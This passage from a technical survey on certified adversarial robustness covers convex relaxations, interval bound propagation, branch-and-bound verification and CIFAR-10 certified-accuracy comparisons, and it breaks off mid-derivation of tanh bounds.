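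Their claim holds only if every operation in the network has a rule. In 2018 they derived dual layers for linear operations, ReLUs, skip connections, batch normalization with fixed statistics, and the hardtanh, a piecewise linear approximation of tanh. For the sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, they referred readers to formulas in another paper, and all their experiments used ReLU networks. Still, three years before Olivier and Raj wrote, extending the method to a new activation required only a new rule.

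A rule for an activation function is easy to find if it does not have to be tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the interval rule for any increasing activation, including the sigmoid and tanh, which is to apply the function to both ends of the interval. A rule that is both tight and fast is harder to find. The fast algorithm of Wong and colleagues needs dual layers that are linear in ν. If a neuron can saturate at both ends, their hardtanh rule meets this condition only when the neuron's pre-activation bounds are symmetric about zero.

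### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is a common layer that keeps a network's internal values in a convenient range. During training, it subtracts each value's mean over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. A certificate requires the network to be a fixed function of one input, but an attacker who changes an image also changes the mean and standard deviation, so Wong and colleagues say that batch normalization is "formally not covered by the approach".

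The problem disappears once training is over, because the layer then uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ:

BN(z) = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Batch normalization with a fixed mean and standard deviation is a linear operation with an exact dual layer. Wong and colleagues suggest treating the current batch's mean and standard deviation as constants during training. The training loss is then no longer guaranteed to upper-bound the worst-case loss, but certificates for the finished network remain valid.

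Wong and colleagues also found that batch normalization made the bound worse, because it centers pre-activations near zero, where ReLUs are most likely to be unstable. Later researchers adopted it anyway. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit a 2021 paper with shortening training schedules and improving results by combining batch normalization with new initialization and regularization methods. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, recommends computing the mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed images and using them for the interval bounds too. It found mistakes in how earlier code handled this step. Some programs used statistics from only part of a batch, and others changed the statistics more than once before updating the weights.

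### A general library

Even with the modular construction, researchers at first still had to derive bounds themselves. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu, Shi and colleagues point out that separate groups had extended linear bounds to residual networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, each with code that worked for only one architecture. They released a library, auto_LiRPA, that derives the bounds automatically for models written in PyTorch.

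The library treats a network as a graph in which each operation is a node. To bound the output, it starts with an expression that contains only the output node. It replaces that node with linear bounds in terms of the node's inputs, then does the same for those inputs, until only the perturbed quantities remain. It replaces a node only after replacing every later node that uses it. With a skip connection, it therefore adds the coefficients from both paths, which may cancel, before it chooses between the upper and lower edges of a relaxation. Besides changes to pixels, Xu and colleagues bounded the effects of replacing words with synonyms and of changing the network's weights.

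The auto_LiRPA documentation now lists interval bounds, several kinds of linear bounds, combinations of the two, and branch and bound for ReLUs and for general nonlinear functions. According to the project's change log, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* page, the library added optimized bounds for the sigmoid, tanh and max pooling in 2021 and for the sine, cosine and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU used in many Transformers) in 2023. The verifier built on the library ranked first on every scored benchmark of the 2025 verification competition.

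*Position* (2025), which questions how much certificates contribute to security, says that bound propagation could handle few architectures until very recently and that only recent work had gone beyond the ReLU. This is too pessimistic, because the 2018 toolkit already included the hardtanh and the 2020 library bounded LSTMs and Transformers.

However, software that has a rule for every operation can still run into problems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, had to fix three faults before the library could run branch and bound on a small Transformer with their method. One fault was that some internal arrays had shapes fixed for a batch of one, so larger batches failed. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested the library on an LSTM and several newer sequence models. No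 run ended in an error, but some ran out of time or memory, and others gave bounds so loose that they were not finite.

Certified training has made little use of this flexibility. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the main methods based on convex relaxations still train standard feedforward ReLU networks, mostly with interval bounds.

### The cost of an exact bound

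Most of the computation goes into finding ℓ and u, because every hidden neuron needs its own value of ‖ν̂₁‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes. A program can compute the contribution of the biases to every neuron in a layer by sending one vector through the network. This doesn't work for the absolute slopes, because the program has to sum over all the paths from each input to a neuron before taking the absolute value, and so must keep the inputs separate.

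Wong and colleagues describe the computation as forward passes through the dual network, one for each input dimension and one for each unstable neuron. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's size.

An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and Tjeng and colleagues found about 121 unstable neurons for a typical image in the certified network, so an exact bound takes roughly 900 passes. One second of audio at 16,000 samples per second requires 16,000 passes for the inputs alone, and ten seconds requires 160,000. Each pass also takes about ten times as long for ten seconds of audio because the network has ten times as many frames to process, so the total work is about a hundred times greater than for one second.

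A graphics card can run many passes at once, but only if they fit in memory. Suppose a layer has 100,000 neurons for one second of audio. The table of slopes from every sample to every neuron has 1.6 billion entries and takes 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. For ten seconds, it takes 640 gigabytes. Early convolutional layers would need less, since each of their neurons depends on only a short stretch of the recording. When Wong and colleagues timed a single convolutional layer on MNIST-sized images, the exact method ran out of memory on one graphics card at roughly 50,000 hidden units.

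### Random projections

To keep the computation in training manageable, Wong and colleagues estimate the sums of absolute slopes with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Let C₁, C₂, … be independent standard Cauchy variables and a₁, a₂, … be fixed numbers. The sum a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy variable multiplied by |a₁| + |a₂| + …, the ℓ1 norm of a. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has a median of 1, so the absolute value of the sum has a median equal to this norm. For the slopes 0.25 and 1.75 in the small network analyzed earlier, the median is 2.

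The algorithm draws r vectors of random Cauchy numbers, with one number per input, and sends them through the dual network. Each neuron receives r random sums, and the median of their absolute values estimates its ‖ν̂₁‖₁. The same approach works for the triangles' contribution to the bound, because max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2. Random vectors estimate the |ν| term, and one non-random vector gives the ν term exactly.

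With random projections, the number of passes no longer depends on the number of inputs or unstable neurons, so the computation needed for training grows only linearly with the size of the network. Wong and colleagues used 50 random vectors in most of their experiments. One second of audio would also need 50, instead of 16,000. On the small MNIST network, training with projections gave a certified error of 4.99% at ε = 0.1, compared with 4.48% for training with the exact bound. As few as ten vectors worked about as well, and an epoch (one pass over the training images) then took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes of memory.

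An estimate cannot serve as a proof, because the median of a random sample is often too low. Wong and colleagues therefore compute the exact bound at test time. This takes less memory than exact training, because the program does not have to store intermediate results for gradients, but it takes just as many passes. A speech model trained with 50 random vectors would still need at least 16,000 passes to certify each one-second test recording.

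They also propose a certificate that holds with high probability. It uses a different estimator and inflates each estimate so that it is unlikely to be too low. For the original MNIST network, the certificate relies on 6,572 estimates, none of which can be too low. To achieve this with 99% probability, they compute each estimate ten times, using 200 random vectors each time, and raise the largest result by 28%. This takes 2,000 vectors, while the exact bound takes roughly 900 passes for a typical image, so the method would save work only for much larger inputs, such as audio.

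Much of the later work avoids the problem by using interval bounds for the hidden neurons and linear bounds only for the final margins. One pass through the network then gives all the hidden bounds, however many inputs there are. The computation still grows with the number of classes, because each class has a margin to bound. Xu and colleagues remove this growth by treating the loss as the network's output, which leaves only one number to bound. This technique, which they call loss fusion, made training on datasets with 200 and 1,000 classes possible. An epoch with loss fusion took three to five times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, and two of their four CIFAR-10 networks ran out of memory on four graphics cards when trained without it.

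### Splitting verification across graphics cards

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease the memory limit by splitting the computation between two graphics cards. They adapted two techniques for training large language models.

Tensor parallelism gives each card half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients in the linear bounds. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per card. In deeper networks, exact intermediate bounds would have required the cards to communicate at every step, so the program used interval bounds for some of the hidden neurons. The final bounds were still sound but much looser than the single-card bounds, by 2.5 to 5.6 for four-layer networks and by up to 792 for a six-layer one, which makes it unlikely that a margin can be proved positive.

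Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Each card assembles a layer's full weight matrix just before using it, then discards it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds were identical to those from one card. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

This second method would probably help little with long recordings, because each card still holds the full set of coefficients, which grows with the number of inputs. It also saved no memory during branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes α take up most of the memory. In one MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes between cards next. They have not tested more than two cards.

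### How looseness builds up

All the looseness in Wong and Kolter's bound starts at unstable neurons. The top edge of an unstable neuron's triangle lies −uℓ/(u − ℓ) above the true output when the pre-activation is zero. The next layer multiplies these gaps by its weights and adds them up. A wider network has more gaps to add, and a deeper one passes them through more layers.

Gaps can also create new unstable neurons. The margin of the small network analyzed earlier was at least 0.5, but the triangle relaxation could prove only 0.25. Suppose the network's output minus 0.4 then enters another ReLU. The true pre-activation is always at least 0.1, so this neuron is always on and needs no relaxation. But the computed bounds run from −0.15 to 2.225, so the method treats the neuron as unstable and applies the triangle relaxation, which allows an output of up to 0.14 where a ReLU would give zero.

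Interval bounds get looser with depth even without unstable neurons. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) shows that the width of each neuron's interval is a sum of the previous layer's widths, weighted by the absolute values of the network's weights, so the widths compound with depth. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out how quickly the bounds loosen in networks with random weights and no activations. They define tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval bound, so a perfect bound has a tightness of 1.

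For two layers with d neurons between them, tightness falls in proportion to 1/√d. The true range depends on a sum of d terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so the sum is of order √d. The interval bound adds their absolute values, which gives a total of order d. With 500 neurons, the tightness is about 0.056. In deeper networks, the limit on tightness is multiplied by this factor for every two layers, so six layers of 500 neurons would have interval bounds more than 5,000 times too wide.

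Training on interval bounds counteracts this but lowers clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a clean accuracy of 81.2%, while interval training gave 0.803 and 63.0%.

### Larger networks and larger budgets

Wong and colleagues used their relaxation to train three networks on CIFAR-10: a small network, a scaled-up version of it, and a network with skip connections.

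| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Clean error, ε = 2/255 | Certified error, ε = 2/255 | Clean error, ε = 8/255 | Certified error, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 38.91% | 52.75% | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 31.28% | 46.59% | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 71.33% | 78.22% |

At the smaller budget, using ten times as many hidden units lowered the certified error by about six percentage points. At the larger budget, the large network had a higher certified error than the small one. The same reversal occurred on MNIST, where the large network had a lower error at ε = 0.1 (3.67% against 4.99%) but a higher error at ε = 0.3 (45.66% against 43.10%).

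The large network's clean error at 8/255 helps to explain this. The network misclassified 80.56% of unmodified images, compared with the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Its certified error was less than three points higher, so very little of that error came from images it classified correctly but could not certify. Training had made the bound fairly tight by producing a network that classified few images correctly.

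Wong and colleagues call this over-regularization. Regularization pushes training toward simpler networks, usually by penalizing large weights. The term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ in the bound works like such a penalty, and a larger budget ε makes it stronger. They report that many weights and whole filters became zero, so the extra capacity of a larger network went unused.

For a small budget, network size mattered less than the buildup of looseness would suggest. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues widened a small network in steps up to 16 times its width. The certified error fell from 6.51% to 4.79% at eight times the width and then rose to 5.27%, which they attribute to overfitting. In another network, going from two convolutional layers to six lowered the certified error from 5.28% to 4.20%. Training evidently kept the bounds tight enough at these depths, though six convolutional layers is still shallow.

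### Cascades

To make up for over-regularization, Wong and colleagues train a cascade of several networks in sequence. They train each network after the first only on the training examples that no earlier network could certify. At test time, the cascade returns the label from the first network that can certify its own prediction. If none can, the cascade gives no certificate.

For the residual network at ε = 2/255, the cascade lowered the reported certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% and raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%. At ε = 8/255, it lowered the certified error from 78.22% to 70.95%.

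These figures are less reliable than those for single networks. The first network's certificate for an image x guarantees that the network gives every image within ε of x the same label, but not that it can certify all of them. An attacker could change x into a nearby x′ that the first network labels correctly but cannot certify. The cascade would then pass x′ to the second network, which might certify a different label. The 36.41% is therefore not a proven limit on the error an attacker can cause.

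### Width, depth and skip connections in later work

Most later evidence comes from training with interval bounds and may not fully apply to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The share of training images they could certify with interval bounds peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the networks kept helping up to 16 times the standard width, though by smaller amounts each time.

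Doubling the width of the standard seven-layer network raised certified accuracy on test images only slightly, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points at 2/255, depending on the training method. In Mao and colleagues' results at 8/255, certified accuracy with plain interval training fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that width helped in every setting.

Kaulen and colleagues tested width and depth again in 2026. They tuned each training method many times and kept the networks for which no other had both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy. At 2/255, a wide seven-layer network did well across the whole range of trade-offs between the two accuracies, but for some methods a five-layer network or the standard seven-layer one was also among those kept. They call this experiment preliminary because they allowed the verifier only 300 seconds per image, which may have favored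 smaller networks. The deepest network they tried had nine layers.

Skip connections seem to matter little. Xu and colleagues compared a plain seven-layer network with three modern designs that use them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the plain network had the lowest certified error, at 66.62%, and the others were between 67.57% and 68.25%. But on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the plain network had the highest error at 1/255, at 87.31%, and the best of the others reached 84.14%. The four networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skip connections. Networks with skip connections can at least be trained this way. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes certified training of an 18-layer residual network with auto_LiRPA as a routine part of a larger experiment.

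Certified training has improved since 2018 by much more than these architectures differ from one another. With the standard seven-layer network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues reached a clean error of 20.13% and a certified error of 35.46%, compared with 31.72% and 46.11% for the 2018 residual network. At 8/255, they reached 49.02% and 64.65%, compared with 71.33% and 78.22%. Part of the improvement comes from a stronger verifier, which could spend up to 1,000 seconds on each image. They also tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in the field, and found that this inflates the results. They conclude that certified training at 8/255 has made only marginal progress since researchers began to use interval bounds.

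## Do tighter relaxations give better guarantees?

For a trained network, a tighter relaxation can certify every image that a looser one can, and perhaps more. But training with a tighter relaxation often produces a worse network, so most current methods train with very loose bounds and verify with much tighter ones.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues set out to measure how much a better relaxation could improve on Wong and Kolter's bound. They defined a family of layer-wise relaxations, which replace each neuron's activation function with a convex set that depends only on the neuron's pre-activation and its bounds ℓ and u. The family includes interval bounds, Wong and Kolter's method and nearly every other relaxation then in use. Its tightest member uses the smallest possible convex set for each neuron, which for a ReLU is the triangle.

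Other researchers had tried to avoid the relaxation by taking the dual of the original, nonconvex problem. Salman and colleagues proved that, for the usual activations, this gives the same bound as the tightest layer-wise relaxation. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

Wong and Kolter's method stops short of the barrier because it uses a formula where it could solve a linear program, both for the final margins and for every ℓ and u. Reaching the barrier takes two linear programs for each hidden neuron and one more for each rival class. Salman and colleagues solved them all on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. These are some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

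| How the network was trained | Budget ε | PGD error | True worst-case error | Best layer-wise bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial training | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial training | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Wong and Kolter's training | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
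| Wong and Kolter's training | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.05, the best bound is almost ten percentage points lower than Wong and Kolter's but still at least twice the true error. For the networks trained with the relaxation, the best bound is nearly exact, but its usefulness is limited because the network trained for ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39.22% of unmodified images.

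They also searched for the largest budget each method could certify on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. For MNIST networks trained without the relaxation, the smallest budget at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. Solving the linear programs exactly closed little of that gap.

### Treating a neuron's inputs together

A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of several inputs, but the triangle relaxation treats the ReLU as a function of that sum alone, without using the individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU as a single operation.

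Take a neuron y = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) whose inputs both lie between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the top edge of the triangle is

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 this allows y = 0.5, although the neuron outputs 0. The smallest convex set over both inputs has two upper limits instead:

y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂

These give y = 0 at the same point. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that the gap between the two relaxations can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

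A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but at any given point an algorithm can find the most restrictive one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can add inequalities as it needs them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a linear programming method on this result, and a faster method that works by substitution. The faster method certified more images than the exact triangle relaxation, the limit that Salman and colleagues had used 22 CPU-years to compute.

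### Relaxing several neurons at once

Relaxing each neuron separately can lose relationships between neurons. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let P = max(x, 0) and N = max(−x, 0). Then P − N always equals x. Separate triangle relaxations don't preserve this equality, because at x = 0 they allow P = 0.5 and N = 0. Relaxing each neuron over all its inputs together does not help, since each neuron here has only one input. A multi-neuron relaxation takes the convex hull of the possible triples (x, P, N), and P − N = x holds everywhere in it.

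Even the best joint relaxation of each layer can fail in a deeper network. If a second layer computes R = max(P − N, 0), then R always equals P, and P − R is always zero. But the first layer can output (P, N) = (1, 0) or (0, 1), so any convex relaxation of it must also allow the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where R = 0 and P − R = 0.5. Only a relaxation that spans both layers can rule this out. The tightest convex relaxation of the whole network would give an exact answer, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding it is as hard as the original problem.

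Semidefinite relaxations link neurons differently. A ReLU's output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0, and the last condition contains products of unknowns. The relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang developed for deep networks handles such products with a positive semidefinite matrix, as their two-layer certificate does. This captures interactions within a layer that the triangle relaxation misses, but Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation is tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

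Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, study the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is tighter than the standard semidefinite one. It writes each pre-activation as the difference of two non-negative numbers, at least one of which is zero. For example, 1.5 becomes 1.5 − 0, and −0.5 becomes 0 − 0.5. Because the matrix in the relaxation represents products of non-negative numbers, every entry is required to be at least zero, a condition the standard relaxation omits. Requiring the matrix to equal BBᵀ for some B with no negative entries would make the program exact, but even checking whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard.

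The usual solvers for these programs slow down rapidly as the matrix grows. Zhang and colleagues replace the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This leaves far fewer unknowns but makes the problem nonconvex again, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum. That value is not a valid lower bound on the margin, so they search for a separate proof that the solution is the global minimum.

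Zhang and colleagues tested random networks with two inputs and small hidden layers. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the two-column method reached the relaxation's minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The test for global optimality produced no false positives, but it currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the one the method was meant to avoid. In a separate timing test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. They leave open whether the relaxation is as tight on larger, trained networks.

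### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases. Once a case fixes an unstable ReLU as on or off, that ReLU no longer needs the triangle relaxation. In the small network analyzed earlier, a single split gives the exact margin. Enough splits always give an exact answer, but Tjeng and colleagues' certified MNIST network averages 121 unstable neurons, which could require more than 10³⁶ cases. Solvers avoid most of them by discarding any case whose bound is already positive.

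Some neurons never need to be split. If a neuron in the last hidden layer raises the margin, the attacker wants its output as low as possible, and the bottom of the triangle is exactly the ReLU's graph. Only neurons that lower the margin loosen the relaxation. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, use this to halve the number of on-off choices in that layer when its weights are evenly divided between positive and negative. They prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP. Their verifier instead treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last, which tightens ℓ and u and leaves fewer unstable neurons in later layers. It was up to 66.7% faster than β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound method.

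According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the leading verifiers of this kind have converged on fast linear bounds, with additional terms to account for the splits, rather than on the tightest relaxations available. These bounds are closely related to Wong and Kolter's. A fast bound lets the verifier examine many more cases, which evidently compensates for its looseness.

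Even so, branch and bound cannot certify most adversarially trained networks. In the same paper, a CIFAR-10 network had 73.26% accuracy at ε = 2/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images with up to 600 seconds per image. It certified none for a similar network at ε = 8/255, and 17.4% for an adversarially trained Tiny ImageNet network at ε = 1/255.

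More computing time seems unlikely to change this much. Kaulen and colleagues cut the verification time limit for CIFAR-10 networks trained with certified training from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, and the ranking of the best configurations stayed the same. For one method, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Why the loosest bound often trains best

Interval bound propagation (IBP) training, which two groups introduced in 2018, computes the loss from interval bounds, usually the loosest available. Because an untrained network's intervals are far too wide to be useful, practitioners raise the perturbation budget gradually from zero, often while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

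*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) tested five relaxations on four datasets. Tighter relaxations generally gave worse results, and none consistently beat IBP, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss and so ought to be a better training target. The paper attributes this to two properties of the bound as a function of the weights: continuity (the bound does not jump when a weight changes slightly) and sensitivity (how strongly the bound responds to such changes).

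A jump can arise with a single neuron. Let q = x + b with x between −1 and 1, and let the margin be max(q, 0) + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. A linear method bounds the ReLU from below with a line αq. CROWN, a widely used linear method, uses the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU, which here means α = 0 when b is negative and α = 1 when b is positive. As b passes zero from below, the margin CROWN proves drops from 0.5 to −0.5, though the network has barely changed, while the interval bound stays at 0.5. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, and the gradient before the drop gives no indication of it.

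Wong and Kolter's choice, α = u/(u − ℓ), changes smoothly, so their bound avoids this problem. It may still be too sensitive to changes in the weights, because changing one early weight alters ℓ and u for its neuron, and therefore the fraction u/(u − ℓ), which affects the bounds and fractions in every later layer. With interval bounds, the effect of changing any single weight is piecewise linear.

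The evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational. In the 2021 experiments, the relaxations with a discontinuous or highly sensitive loss got worse results, but five relaxations are too few to separate the two causes convincingly. The researchers also built loose relaxations with adjustable properties and used them to train MNIST networks with four random seeds. They found that the trade-off between continuity and tightness could change between settings. *CTBENCH* cites an attempt to remove the jumps by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise, but reports that interval bounds remained the most effective for training.

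Part of the paradox comes from measuring the looseness of a network's interval bounds before IBP training, which itself makes them fairly tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* credits Mao and colleagues with showing that training without interval bounds does not have this effect.

The paradox also has exceptions. In the CTBENCH results for CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds only for the final margins, certified 57.11% of test images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP did better, with 35.28% compared with 32.59% for CROWN-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, CROWN-IBP certified 22.14% and IBP certified 19.82%.

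Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic tuner to set how far CROWN-IBP moved from linear bounds to interval bounds during training. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255 came from keeping more of the linear bounds, while at 8/255 it required switching almost entirely to intervals. Tighter bounds therefore seem to help at small budgets and hurt at large ones. That would fit the proposed causes, since a larger budget makes more neurons unstable and gives the slopes more influence on the loss.

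### Mixing attacks with bounds

IBP solves the training problem at a high price in clean accuracy. Newer methods weaken its influence by combining interval bounds with an attack:

- SABR first runs PGD to find a bad input, then computes interval bounds over a small box around it instead of the full range of perturbations.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other. STAPS does the same with SABR's small box.
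- MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average, (1 − w)·L_PGD + w·L_IBP.

In the small network analyzed earlier, the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the interval bound is 0.97. If the attack finds the worst case, MTL-IBP's weighted average with w = 0.1 is 0.52, which is closer to the true loss than the triangle relaxation's 0.58. But this average is not an upper bound. It may fall below the true loss with a weaker attack or a smaller w, so a low value does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. All these methods rely on branch and bound to certify the trained network.

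A small weight on the interval loss is often sufficient. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005 for its own method on Tiny ImageNet. As the weight fell, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

The CTBENCH measurements help explain why so little is needed. At small perturbation budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, with a tightness close to zero. Interval bounds would prove little about these networks, but certified training had also reduced the number of unstable neurons, which leaves branch and bound with far fewer cases to check. In one comparison on MNIST, certified training left about a third as many unstable neurons as adversarial training. At large budgets the pattern was less clear, and loosening the bounds sometimes lowered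 certified accuracy.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network, the student, learns to imitate. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the student to give an attacked image the same output probabilities that the teacher gives the unmodified image, and uses a separate interval loss to keep the student easy to verify.

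### Current accuracies on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies, so higher is better. The first row is the residual network that Wong and colleagues trained with their relaxation. The rows from IBP to MTL-IBP are from CTBENCH, and the last three are from the AD-CERT comparison.

| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 28.67% | 21.78% |
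| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, IBP accounts for nearly all of the gain in certified accuracy among ReLU networks since 2018, and later work has added about half a percentage point. At 2/255, IBP is only two percentage points ahead of the 2018 network, and most of the gain came from combining attacks with bounds in training. Architectures and verifiers also improved over this period, so not all of the gain is due to the training loss.

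The newest methods differ too little to rank with much confidence. Over six training runs, CC-Dist averaged 35.05% at 8/255, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way, a margin larger than its distance from AD-CERT in the table. When rerun for the AD-CERT experiments, CC-Dist certified only 59.80% at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. But the CC-Dist paper reports nearly five points more, so the rerun probably did not show the method at its best. Kaulen and colleagues found that the choice among the older methods depends on one's priorities. At small budgets, SABR tended to give higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly stronger guarantees.

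SortNet, which uses no relaxation, has the best guarantee at 8/255. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so changing every input value by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. The prediction therefore cannot change if the top score exceeds every other by more than 2ε. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

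A better verifier would now add little. The AD-CERT network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.39% at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 3.3 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively. Making the network verifiable lowers its accuracy on unmodified images by much more. At 8/255, its adversarially trained teacher classified 73.55% of these images correctly, almost 20 points more than the AD-CERT network.

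Many of the remaining failures seem to come from the images rather than from any one training method. In CTBENCH's MNIST experiments at ε = 0.3, six methods each certified about 94% of the 10,000 test images. All six failed to certify the same 452 images. If their failures were independent, there would be practically no such images.

Wong and Kolter's relaxation is therefore no longer the current method for certified training; interval bounds combined with attacks have replaced it. Researchers still turn guaranteed margins into a loss the way Wong and Kolter did, and modern verifiers rely heavily on similar linear bounds. Olivier and Raj's objection could rule out convex relaxation for speech only if it also applied to the newer training methods.

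## How are activations other than ReLU, and attention, bounded?

Wong and Kolter's method uses the ReLU's shape only to choose a straight line above the function and another below it. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU each need a different pair of lines, but the rest of the calculation stays the same. Attention and layer normalization are harder to bound because they multiply and divide quantities that the attacker can change. These operations also have linear bounds, but they are usually looser.

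### Why the ReLU is the easy case

A stable ReLU needs no relaxation, and an unstable one can be bounded with the triangle relaxation. A function such as tanh is curved, so relaxing it adds some looseness at every neuron, and finding the best bounding line may take a numerical search.

One advantage of smooth curves is that they are nearly straight over a narrow range. On [1, 1.2], two parallel lines only 0.003 apart can enclose tanh. Halving the width of a narrow range cuts the gap between the lines to about a quarter, while halving the range of an unstable ReLU only halves its gap.

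### Enclosing tanh between two lines

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, gave rules for tanh, sigmoid and arctan as part of their CROWN method. All three functions are S-shaped: convex (curving upward) for negative inputs and concave (curving downward) for positive ones. The rules use tangents and the chord, the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph over the range from ℓ to u:

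- If ℓ ≥ 0, the function is concave. The chord is the lower line, and a tangent at any point in the range can be the upper line.
- If u ≤ 0, the function is convex. The chord is the upper line, and any tangent can be the lower line.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. If the point of contact would lie outside the range, the chord takes the tangent's place.

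Take tanh on [−1, 2], which is the mixed case. The slope of tanh at d is 1 − tanh²d, so the upper line has to satisfy

(tanh d − tanh(−1)) / (d + 1) = 1 − tanh²d

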